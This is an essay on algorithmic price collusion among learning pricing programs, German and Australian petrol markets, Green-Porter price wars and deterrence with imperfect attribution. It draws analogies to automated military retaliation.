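Two armies in a Nash equilibrium can keep testing each other's resolve without deterrence failing, because each test confirms that attacking brings no benefit. If they are in a self-confirming equilibrium instead, peace may last only until one side tries a move it has not tried before.

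### Strangers with learning switched off

In the rematching experiment described earlier, Calvano and colleagues let the programs keep learning after they met their new partners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, used the same market with a grid of 20 prices but switched learning off to test what each program had already learned. Programs from different training sessions fell back to competitive play on average, even when the sessions differed only in their random numbers. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a program adapts so closely to its training data, here the behaviour of one partner, that it does badly elsewhere.

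Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 2,000 random matchings from their population. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 between original partners to 0.134 between programs that had not trained together. It was still only 0.138 when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. This suggests that the programs failed to collude because each had learned how to respond to other prices only in combination with its original partner, not because they had settled on different prices.

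There may still have been deterrence within the original pairs, since even a real threat can fail if the other side cannot recognize it. But a military system has to face opponents trained by someone else, so a threat that works only against its training partner is of little use.

Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion survive rematching across a range of market settings by showing each program only its own last price, so that it had to learn simpler patterns that depended less on a particular partner. This does not solve the problem for deterrence, because a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate against a cut. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that programs that cannot observe their rivals can still sustain high prices through what he calls self-punishment. The scheme depends only on the program's own past behaviour, so a rival with a different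 policy could undercut it without being punished.

Den Boer and colleagues point out that training also requires both firms to use the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and to start at the same moment. They think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. Opposing armies would be even less likely than firms to arrange it.

### High prices without threats

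Economists have proposed several explanations for how prices could stay high even if retaliation is not what holds them up. In each, the firms charge high prices because they have misjudged how much they would earn by charging less.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes point out that a Q-learning program updates only the value of the price it charged and learns nothing about the other 14. In their alternative, synchronous learning, the program also calculates what each other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates the values of all 15 prices. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary of the result, this brings prices down to the competitive level when the programs are set to maximise only current profit. The method requires someone to give the program enough information about demand to make the calculation.

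Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace cooperation to errors that the two programs share. Without discounting, two memoryless programs playing the prisoner's dilemma from the first section each record a value of about 2 for cooperating after a spell of mutual cooperation. If both then switch to defection, each earns 1 per round, and its estimate for defection falls towards 1. Its estimate for cooperation hardly changes because it rarely cooperates. Eventually the estimate for defection falls below the estimate for cooperation in both programs at about the same time, and both switch back. If one program then tries defection while the other cooperates, it earns 3, which can start the cycle again.

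Neither program can threaten the other, because neither has memory. The high payoffs depend on both programs being wrong in the same way at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the effect disappears when the programs explore carefully or work out what other actions would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend their analysis to pairs in which one program explores more than the other.

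Abada and Lambin give a related explanation, which den Boer and colleagues summarise as insufficient exploration. On this account, the programs stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would earn more. In separate work, Lambin argues that the high prices arise because both programs learn at the same time, and that the apparent rewards and punishments are spurious.

The most recent explanation concerns a simpler kind of software, which many firms do use. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, leave out their competitors' prices, and charge whatever price the curve says is best. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that production costs nothing and firm 1 sells

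q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂.

The competitive price is 4 and the joint-monopoly price is 6. If the two firms' past prices varied independently around 4, firm 1 will estimate its demand as 16 − 2p₁ and charge 4. But if the two prices always moved together, firm 1's sales will have fallen by only 1 each time p₁ rose by 1, because p₂ rose as well. Firm 1 will then estimate its demand as 12 − p₁ and charge 6, simply because it has misjudged how its customers respond to its price.

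Baek and colleagues show that firms' prices can become correlated even when each firm starts with independent random prices. If the firms' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, the firms later adjust their prices in the same direction, which creates a lasting correlation. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet this condition. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations calibrated to the Greater Boston rental market.

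An opponent that undercut any of these firms would gain. More exploration or fuller evaluation should remove the high prices in the first three accounts, but a firm with the wrong demand model may keep misreading its data however much it collects. If military systems held back for reasons like these, their restraint would be the fragile kind described in the first section.

### The case for genuine collusion

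Calvano and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in a short 2023 paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* They agree that learning programs can reach high prices without colluding, which they call spurious collusion. They argue that it depends on how the programs explore.

One common method, optimistic initialisation, starts every value in the table far too high. Each price the program tries then earns less than estimated, so the program moves on to another, until the estimates fall to realistic levels. The alternative is random exploration, which Calvano and colleagues used in 2020. They compared the two methods in a market where the products are identical, each unit costs 1, and customers will pay up to 2. They first gave the programs no memory, which makes retaliation impossible. With optimistic initialisation, prices still ended well above cost. With random exploration,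 they almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

They then gave the programs one period of memory and varied the discount factor, δ. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when δ was close to zero, although a later price war cannot deter a program that ignores the future. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ and rose as δ increased, until the programs earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. Patient programs that had explored at random punished forced price cuts, but optimistic programs with no memory or no patience did not.

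Like the 2020 results, this is good evidence that future losses affect what the programs learn. It is not conclusive, because changing δ may also change how quickly a program learns. It also does not show that the punishment is enough to deter a well-planned deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the punishment works against single price cuts, but describe the deterrence as incomplete.

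Calvano and colleagues reply that punishing a rival for raising its price is compatible with genuine collusion, because a grim-trigger strategy does the same. They admit that it is puzzling for programs to learn this by trial and error.

Other studies also provide evidence that learning can produce real retaliation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough for its author to interpret the learned strategies directly, and finds that the most successful Q-learning programs learn win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a Q-learning program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against itself moves towards that strategy. In that setting, however, both sides share one Q-table, which opposing armies would not do.

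The evidence is more mixed for neural networks. Frick found that a one-period deviation was unprofitable in only 36 percent of tests, but the profitable deviations usually gained so little that many of the remaining pairs were close to an equilibrium when only single deviations are considered. He concludes that high prices are mutual best responses where a one-period deviation is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show that this inference can be wrong, at least for Q-learning.

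Koulouris and Campajola's *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of learned punishment in deep-learning agents. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods. Selling quickly pushes the price down for both, so their joint result is best when both sell at a steady pace, but each can gain by selling ahead of the other. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs with proximal policy optimisation. Within each episode, each agent had access to the history of prices and its own trades, but could observe the other's trades only through their effect on the price. In all ten pairs, both agents ended up with lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium.

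Koulouris and Campajola searched for a profitable deviation by training a new agent against an opponent that always followed the pairs' average selling schedule. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of the new agent's plan before returning to its own policy. From the second period, the other agent sold faster and pushed the price down. In all 10,000 test episodes, the deviating agent lost more from this response than it had stood to gain. During training, similar deviations had become more common until about episode 18,000 and then declined, as one would expect if the agents were learning that they were unprofitable.

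The punishing agent earned about as much as it would have by ignoring the deviation. But some of the alternative schedules that Koulouris and Campajola sampled would have earned it more and hurt the other agent less. So its policy was not the best response to the deviation, and further training might weaken the punishment. Koulouris and Campajola also set random price movements almost to zero, so price changes indicated almost perfectly what the other agent had done.

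The critics and the defenders have tested different things. Calvano and colleagues and Frick tested price changes that last one period, and Koulouris and Campajola tested a single opening trade. Epivent and Lambin added price rises. Den Boer and colleagues checked every possible policy, but only with two prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso considered every possible plan with 15 prices, but only against frozen Q-learning programs.

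Their exact calculation works because the table has only 225 states. A neural network that takes in continuous prices or a long history has far too many. Researchers can instead approximate the calculation by training a new agent against an opponent that has stopped learning but still responds, and seeing whether the agent finds a profitable strategy. Koulouris and Campajola trained their new agent only against a fixed schedule, which could not retaliate. They report that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) ran similar best-response experiments in simulated electricity markets and found temporary punishment followed by recovery in some market configurations.

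## German petrol stations that adopted pricing software

The experiments so far used simulated markets. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, some of which seem to have begun using self-learning pricing software around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) estimated how the software changed stations' margins, the gap between the retail price and the cost of the fuel. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

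Germany suits such a study because its stations have had to report every price change in real time since August 2013. A government office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, passes the prices to websites and apps so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Competitors can read them too, so German stations can see each other's prices almost as exactly as Calvano and colleagues' programs could. Assad and colleagues had the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

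Much less is known about the software. In an early draft, Assad and colleagues (2020) describe one product, Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. It trains on a station's past transactions, its competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices to maximise profit and adjusts itself based on the resulting sales. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a2i had begun to offer its services to stations in Germany.

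### How the researchers inferred adoption

No public record shows which stations bought pricing software, or when, so Assad and colleagues looked for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how a station sets its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, list the four markers of adoption in a summary of the accepted article: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors' price changes, the response to crude oil price shocks, and the response to local weather shocks.

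For each marker at each station, the researchers tested every week in a long window as a possible break date. They calculated how much better a model fitted the data if it allowed the station's behaviour to differ before and after that week, and chose the week with the largest improvement as the candidate date. Because a single marker can shift for many reasons, they counted a station as an adopter only if the candidate dates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test. Some candidate dates must coincide by chance, but most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

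Comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. A station might adopt because it has a new, more skilful manager or because local conditions are changing, and either could affect margins directly. The researchers therefore used the brand's decision to adopt as an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but affects its margins in no other way. Headquarters can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, as brands had done with electronic payment, and its decision should not depend on the circumstances of one station.

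The brands' decisions were not public either, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that appeared to have adopted the software. The method relies only on the part of a station's adoption that this share predicts. It could still mislead if a brand introduced the software together with another pricing change. But a change unrelated to competition should also have raised margins at the brand's isolated stations, and they found no such rise.

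### Margins with and without local rivals

Clark and Ershov estimate that margins rose by about 15 percent on average after stations adopted the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted it, compared with markets where none did. Earlier versions of the study, including a working paper that Assad issued through Queen's University in Canada, had lower figures.

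| Version | Markers of adoption | Share of stations that adopted | Average rise in margins | Rise where all stations in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 draft | 3, two within eight weeks | about 30% | 12% | nearly 30% |
| Queen's working paper | | | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | 3, two within four weeks | about 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted article | 4, two within four weeks | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% |

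The small markets in the three earlier versions had two stations each, and the accepted article added markets with three. Some of the differences between versions are smaller than they look. From the July 2020 draft to the January 2021 draft, the estimated margin increase in two-station markets fell from 3.4 to 3.2 cents per litre but rose from nearly 30 to 38 percent, so the later draft must have used a lower starting margin. The pattern across markets was the same in every version.

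In their January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues treated a station as a local monopolist if it had no competitor in its postcode. Monopolists that adopted the software saw no statistically significant change in their average margins, and their highest prices fell. Average margins rose by 0.9 cents per litre at adopters with competitors. The software is therefore unlikely to have raised margins mainly by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, since monopolists would benefit from that too. In two-station markets where only one station adopted the software, average margins did not change.

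Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. By then, if one station cut its price, the other was more likely than before to cut its own at once, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival cuts its price too.

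This pattern fits learned collusion well. Collusion needs a rival, and if both sides must take part, a single program should achieve little. Learning takes time, which would explain the delay. The response to price cuts is also more selective than in the simulations, where trained Q-learning programs started price wars after price rises as well as cuts.

However, the delay is weaker evidence than it seems. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day by early 2026. At 20 changes a day, a station makes 7,300 a year, less than 2 percent of what the fastest of Calvano and colleagues' sessions needed. The commercial programs may learn faster, and they start with historical data. But managers may also have taken a year to adjust the settings, or people at rival stations may have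 taken that long to notice that price cuts no longer brought in customers.

### Why the price data cannot show retaliation

Several different programs could have produced these prices. The researchers could not inspect the software, so they don't know whether it learned to follow price cuts or was programmed to. They also had to infer which stations used it, partly from how fast stations responded to competitors, so the stations they classify as adopters will tend to respond faster almost by definition. Only the difference between the responses to price cuts and to price rises avoids this problem.

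A station that answers a competitor's price cut with its own is not necessarily punishing the competitor, either. A station that cares only about today's profit will usually do the same to avoid losing customers. To identify punishment, researchers would need to know that the station cut its price further than its current profit justified, and that the original cut lost money as a result. Calvano and colleagues could establish this because they knew the demand formula and could force a program to cut its price. Market data contain only the prices that stations actually charged, and researchers cannot rerun the same period with one station undercutting the others.

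Even identifying a deviation is hard, because German petrol prices move in cycles, rising sharply and then falling gradually. Jung and colleagues report that the number of cycles grew over the years from one a day to seven or eight. Most price cuts in such a market are part of this normal pattern rather than departures from a stable high price.

Two competing stations may also have bought the same software. Clark and Ershov point out that a supplier with data from both could coordinate their prices, as the organiser of a cartel would. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a current case in which customers allege that Californian petrol stations did something similar. If a shared supplier explains the German result, that result isn't relevant to deterrence, because opposing armies don't buy their systems from the same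 company and let it pool their data.

### High prices from speed alone

The main alternative explanation to learned collusion is that fast, automatic responses raise prices by themselves. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied five online sellers of allergy medicines, which could change their prices anywhere from once a week to several times an hour. The faster sellers responded quickly to the slower ones and charged less. Brown and MacKay showed that a difference in speed between two firms can raise both firms' prices even if neither colludes.

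Friberg (2024), in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish competition authority, illustrates this with the same demand as in the earlier example of firms that misjudge their customers. Production costs nothing, and each firm sells

q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂.

If both firms set their prices at the same moment, each charges 4 and earns 32. Suppose instead that firm 2 has software that detects firm 1's price and immediately sets firm 2's most profitable price in response, which is (12 + p₁)/4. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will undercut any price above 4, but will also charge more if firm 1 does. Firm 1's best price is now about 4.29, and firm 2 responds with 4.07. Firm 1 earns 32.14 and firm 2 earns 33.15, so both earn more than before, even though neither punishes the other or needs to care about the future.

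The effect in this example is small, but it grows if the fast firm can also commit to a rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) considers a firm that sets its software to follow a rule and rarely changes it. Suppose firm 2's rule is to match firm 1's price instantly. Firm 1 then sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₁ = 12 − p₁ units, and its best price is 6, the joint-monopoly price. If firm 2 stayed at 6, firm 1 could cut its price to 4.5 and earn 40.5. Because firm 2 matches the cut, firm 1 would earn only 33.75, less than the 36 it earns by staying at 6.

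Brown and MacKay call this coercion. It resembles deterrence more closely than the first example does, since the threat of a matching cut keeps firm 1's price high. But firm 2's threat comes from a rule that someone chose, and it works even if the opponent ignores the future and doesn't know about the rule. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a firm that saw only its own prices and profits, and adjusted its price step by step towards higher profit, still ended up charging more than the competitive price.

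Faster responses can also support ordinary collusion between people, because they leave less time to profit from a price cut. Two station owners who already wanted to keep prices high might find that easier with software that only monitors prices and responds to changes.

The German results do not fit Brown and MacKay's account perfectly. If a difference in speed raises prices, margins should have risen when only one of two stations adopted the software, and they did not. The year's delay before margins rose is also hard to explain if pricing rules take effect from the first day. However, Brown and MacKay also show that prices stay above the competitive level when both firms commit to rules that respond to each other's prices, so two adopters could keep prices high without learning to collude. Learned collusion explains more of the German pattern, but the evidence for it is indirect.

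If the German pricing programs learned to respond to price cuts, military systems might also learn to respond to attacks. But if someone programmed the response, the German case shows only that a quick, automatic threat can work, and strategists have long known how to make threats without machine learning.

### Later evidence from petrol and other markets

Swedish data provide a partial check on the German results, because Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew exactly when each station switched on its software. He studied the four largest chains from January 2021 to August 2023. Only a handful of stations, all in one chain, used self-learning programs, starting in 2022. These stations changed their prices much more often and by smaller amounts than comparable stations, and their margins were slightly lower. They also charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

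This agrees with the German finding that a single adopter does not raise margins. It doesn't show what happens when two learning programs compete, since Sweden had no such markets, and the stations had used the software for less than two years. Programs that follow fixed rules were far more common, with three of the four chains using them. In markets with two stations, these programs responded to price cuts faster than people did. So the quick response that Assad and colleagues found in Germany can occur without learning.

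In other markets, people and fixed rules also produce patterns that could be mistaken for learned behaviour. According to Friberg, Leon Musolff studied Amazon sellers whose software undercuts a competitor step by step until it reaches a floor, then jumps back to a high price. The seller chooses both the floor and the jump. Friberg also describes work by Matthew Leisten on Australian petrol prices, which suggests that software makes the gradual cuts and people raise prices again.

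The strongest support for Brown and MacKay's account comes from a legal settlement in Australia. Five large petrol retailers had been sharing their prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private platform, Informed Sources. The competition authority thought this helped them coordinate, and under the settlement one retailer left the platform. That retailer could no longer follow its competitors' prices closely, but they could still follow its prices because Informed Sources collected them by hand. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that competition then weakened.

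In the 2023 working paper, Byrne and colleagues estimate that margins rose by 5.9 cents per litre for the retailer that left and 3.4 cents for the others, or around 50 percent. The retailer that left changed its prices less often and lost a third of its market share, but its profits still rose by 4 percent, while the others' profits rose by 38 to 77 percent. As in Friberg's example, the slower firm charged more and its profits rose less. The researchers knew which firm had changed and when, so the evidence for causation is stronger than in Germany. The result also complicates the idea that restraint depends on each side seeing what the other does, since prices rose after one side could no longer see what the others were doing.

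From 1 April 2026, a German law allowed stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. Jung and colleagues compared the 28 days before and after the change and found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. The increase was largest at the start and then faded, whereas margins had risen slowly after stations adopted pricing software. The law came in during an energy crisis, and the study had no comparison group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, the law raised petrol margins by at least as much as the software had.

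Petrol retailers in Melbourne came closest to learning through price wars. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes how they tested each other's strategies for three years, with several price wars, before settling on a stable arrangement. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that margins rose by about 30 percent over the seven years of the study. Byrne calls this bargaining, because the companies used price changes on the Informed Sources platform to signal to each other. They had no formal agreement, but they did have a channel of communication, which Calvano and colleagues' programs lacked.

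## Punishing a rival whose moves are seen through noise

Armies rarely see each other's moves as clearly as German petrol stations see each other's prices. A missing drone may have crashed or been shot down, and a failed network may have been attacked or badly maintained. Firms have a similar problem when their rivals can cut prices in secret. Green and Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that firms can still collude, but only if they are willing to fight price wars that sometimes start when nobody has cheated.

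### Price wars without cheating

In Green and Porter's model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and on demand, which varies at random. Firms see the price but not demand or their rivals' output, so a low price may mean that a rival produced too much or that customers wanted less.

The firms collude by keeping output low as long as the price stays above a certain level, the trigger price. If the price falls below it, for whatever reason, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then return to low output.

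The condition for cooperation from the first section needs two more quantities. Let g be the chance per period that a war starts when nobody has cheated, and h the chance when one firm has. If a war lasts L periods, a period of cooperation is worth more than permanent competition by

v = (C − N) / (1 − δ + gδ(1 − δᴸ)),

and cheating does not pay if

D − C ≤ (h − g) δ(1 − δᴸ) v.

This simplifies Green and Porter's version, in which a firm can cheat by any amount. The right side multiplies the cost of a war by h − g, the amount by which cheating raises the chance of one. With the profits from the first section, δ = 0.95, a false-alarm chance of 1 percent and five-period wars, a war costs about 0.47 and cheating gains 0.074. Cheating is therefore deterred only if it raises the chance of a war by at least 16 percentage points. A rival that was equally likely to retaliate whether or not the firm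 cheated would not deter cheating, however often it retaliated.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price comes from weak demand. They still respond to low prices by starting a price war, because if they ignored them, each firm could overproduce without being punished. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

In this model, price wars are part of how a cartel works, although economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was breaking down. Green and Porter give the example of a market where prices are set weekly, a war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in any week of cooperation, and each war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend a fifth of their time at war. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. Occasional skirmishes between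 two armies might likewise be part of an arrangement that is working. The firms may also do best by restricting output less than a monopolist would, because this reduces the temptation to cheat, so fewer and shorter wars are needed to deter it.

The model assumes that all firms see the same price, so they agree on when a price war begins and ends. Armies have their own sensors and keep the readings secret. If one side reacts to a false alarm, the other sees an unprovoked attack and may retaliate just as the first side is ready to stop.

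### Programs that see only the market price

Green and Porter thought their scheme was too complex for firms to coordinate without an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) tested whether Q-learning programs could learn a similar scheme without one.

Two programs each choose one of 15 output levels, from 70 to 105. Production costs nothing, and the price is a random demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus total output. At average demand, each program produces 100 and earns 10,000 under competition, or produces 75 and earns 11,250 under full collusion. The programs remember only the last price. Suppose that both are meant to produce 75 and the price is 140. The rival could have produced 75 when demand was 290, or 95 when demand was 310.

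The learning settings were the same as in the 2020 experiment. The programs reached an average profit gain of 76 percent across 1,000 sessions. To find out how much of the shortfall came from poor monitoring, Calzolari and colleagues also ran programs that observed each other's exact output, with and without random demand. They then repeated the experiment with larger shocks, using five demand levels from 250 to 350 and a wider range of outputs.

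| Average profit gain | Constant demand | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs observe each other's output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Programs observe only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

Small shocks lowered the profit gain by about 4 points when the programs could observe output and by about 13 when they could not. The 9-point difference is the estimated effect of poor monitoring, and it was about 18 points with large shocks. When demand was constant, the programs that saw only the price did better than those that saw outputs, perhaps because they had a smaller table to fill and simpler strategies to coordinate.

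A program that remembers only the last period cannot follow Green and Porter's scheme exactly. High output during a price war keeps the price below the trigger, so the war would never end. The learned policies avoided this by adjusting output to the last price. On average, the lower that price was, the more a program produced, but the increase was small enough for the next price to be somewhat higher. Programs then raised output by less in the following period, and the price war gradually ended.

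Calzolari and colleagues forced one program to raise its output while holding demand fixed. The rival raised its output too, and both gradually returned to normal. The punishment was harsher when demand was low, because the price then fell too far for weak demand alone to explain. The programs also started price wars after bad demand shocks alone, as the theory requires.

The result suggests that learned restraint can cope with noise, but the noise in this test was easy to see through. Both programs saw the same price, and a firm that knew its own output could have worked out its rival's from about two-thirds of the possible prices. The smooth response is also an average over sessions whose policies varied a great deal. The test again forced only a single move, so it doesn't show whether a longer plan could exploit the rival.

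### When more noise changes the mechanism

Informed traders can hide more easily in financial markets, because their orders mix with those of people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated trading programs with private information about an asset. A trader who uses such information aggressively reveals it through the price, so the programs earn more together if they all trade cautiously. They learned to do so without communicating.

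Why they did so depended on the market. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs used price triggers when noise trading posed little risk and investors who do not respond to information were very common. In other conditions, caution came from a learning error the researchers call over-pruning bias. Roughly, a program tries an aggressive strategy, loses money by bad luck and drops the strategy too soon, so it gets no chance to correct its estimate of how well the strategy works.

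Like the high prices that result from too little exploration, this kind of caution involves no threat, and battlefields are probably noisy enough to produce it. But the amount of noise alone does not determine the outcome. In the theoretical paper *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, Possnig (2026) finds that whether algorithms learn to compete or collude depends on the combination of what they can monitor and market conditions.

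### False alarms and the speed of decisions

In Green and Porter's model, the share of time spent at peace is 1/(1 + gL), where g is the chance of a false alarm in each peaceful period and L is the number of periods a war lasts. If g is 1 percent and L is five, that share is 1/1.05, so the two sides spend about 5 percent of their time in conflict, which firms could tolerate.

If the war never ends, the relevant measure is how long peace lasts before the first false alarm, which averages 1/g periods. Two grim-trigger policies would face this problem, and so might the pair that Frick mapped in detail, which stayed at a low price after a large deviation.

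Suppose each decision has a one in a million chance of producing a false alarm that starts a war. If the system decides once an hour, peace lasts about 114 years on average. At one decision a second, it lasts less than 12 days. If each side's system can start the war through independent errors, both averages fall by half. In each case, the war has a 63 percent chance of starting before the average time is up.

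These figures assume that every decision has the same chance of error, independent of all earlier decisions. Real errors often persist. If a system takes a reading every second but the source of noise changes only once an hour, its 3,600 readings in that hour carry only one chance of a false alarm. If that chance is one in a million each hour, expected peace is again about 114 years. Faster decisions shorten the peace only to the extent that they add new chances of error. They could lengthen it if the system used the extra readings to check an alarm before acting.

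Persistent demand shocks helped the pricing programs that Calzolari and colleagues studied, raising their profit gain to 87 percent when the shocks were strongly correlated over time. But a persistent sensor error is hard to catch by checking again, because the same faulty sensor will repeat its first reading. The chance of error will also probably change in a crisis, when both sides move more forces and have more ambiguous signals to interpret.

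### Retaliating against the wrong attacker

When there are more than two armed parties, a defender may know that someone attacked without knowing who. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky study this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with cyberwarfare in mind. Their model covers a single encounter between players who reason about probabilities, so it does not involve learning.

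One of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then receives a noisy signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. It wants to retaliate against the guilty party but suffers a loss if it hits an innocent one. If the gain from successful retaliation is a quarter of the loss from a mistake, the defender retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure. An attacker strikes if its benefit, as a fraction of the harm retaliation would do to it, is greater than the amount by which striking raises its chance of facing retaliation. As in the price-war calculation, an attacker who would be punished anyway has less reason to hold back.

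Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors, each with real examples:

- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate such an attack.
- **Detection failure.** The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage.
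- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried them out.

Because of these errors, one attacker's behavior affects others who have nothing to do with it. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after every detected attack and suspect the others less. The others can then attack with less fear of retaliation. For example, a country that concentrates on deterring its two main rivals may encourage smaller opponents, whose attacks then make it easier for the main rivals to avoid suspicion.

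Better information often strengthens deterrence. Fewer false alarms always help, because the defender can trust its signals more. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can correctly identify who launched the additional ones, or if better detection doesn't change how accurately it identifies attackers. But the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to retaliate, because an attack of uncertain origin makes it harder to attribute other attacks that produce the same signal.

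For the same reason, better detection can weaken deterrence. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and receives signal 1 after the rest. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go undetected, produce signal 1 or produce signal 2. Signal 2 therefore proves that Saudi Arabia attacked, and after signal 1 the probability that Israel attacked is 76 percent. Iran retaliates after either signal, which limits Israel to attacking on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia to 50 percent.

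Now Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, which produce signal 2. That signal no longer proves that Saudi Arabia attacked, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks behind signal 1 are now Saudi, so when Iran sees signal 1, its confidence that Israel attacked falls below 75 percent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

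More precise evidence can similarly weaken deterrence even when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose that the United States retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When it next sees an attack from those servers without the code, it may doubt that North Korea was responsible and hold back. If North Korea expects that, it will attack more.

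The model's defender adjusts its suspicions when its opponents' behaviour changes. A policy frozen after training would keep responding according to how often each opponent had attacked in training, even if one of them had since become more aggressive and made it easier for the others to hide their attacks.

### What forgiveness costs

A short, mild response reduces the damage from a false alarm, but it also weakens the threat. The price-war calculation roughly measures this trade-off, again using a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the profits from the first section.

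| Length of the war | Time spent at war | How much cheating must raise the chance of war to be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1% | about 70 percentage points |
| 5 periods | 5% | about 16 points |
| 20 periods | 17% | about 6 points |
| Endless | All the time, after 100 periods of peace on average | about 4 points |

A side that detects most attacks can therefore end its retaliation quickly and still deter its rival. If it detected only one attack in ten, it would need long wars to deter, which would also make its false alarms more damaging.

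Economic theory does not generally favour mild responses. A milder punishment has to follow a wider range of signals to deter equally well, and David Pearce explained in a 1992 survey, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the optimal cartel that Pearce, Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti derived, firms punish only on the clearest evidence, but then as severely as they can. This rule makes sense for firms that survive the punishment and cooperate again, but it is dangerous if one mistaken punishment could cause irreversible losses.

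Deciding the response in advance is another way to limit mistakes. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender deters better if it can commit to a retaliation policy before any attack, but that the policy should not be harsher in every case. It may need to be milder when the attacker's identity is especially uncertain. Their policy article *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not.

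A frozen military policy could provide that kind of commitment, since it would not change after an attack. But the opponent has to know about it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attack by signalling its capacity to retaliate, even if the attacker cannot verify the signal. A program that has learned only to retaliate might send no such signal until it retaliates.

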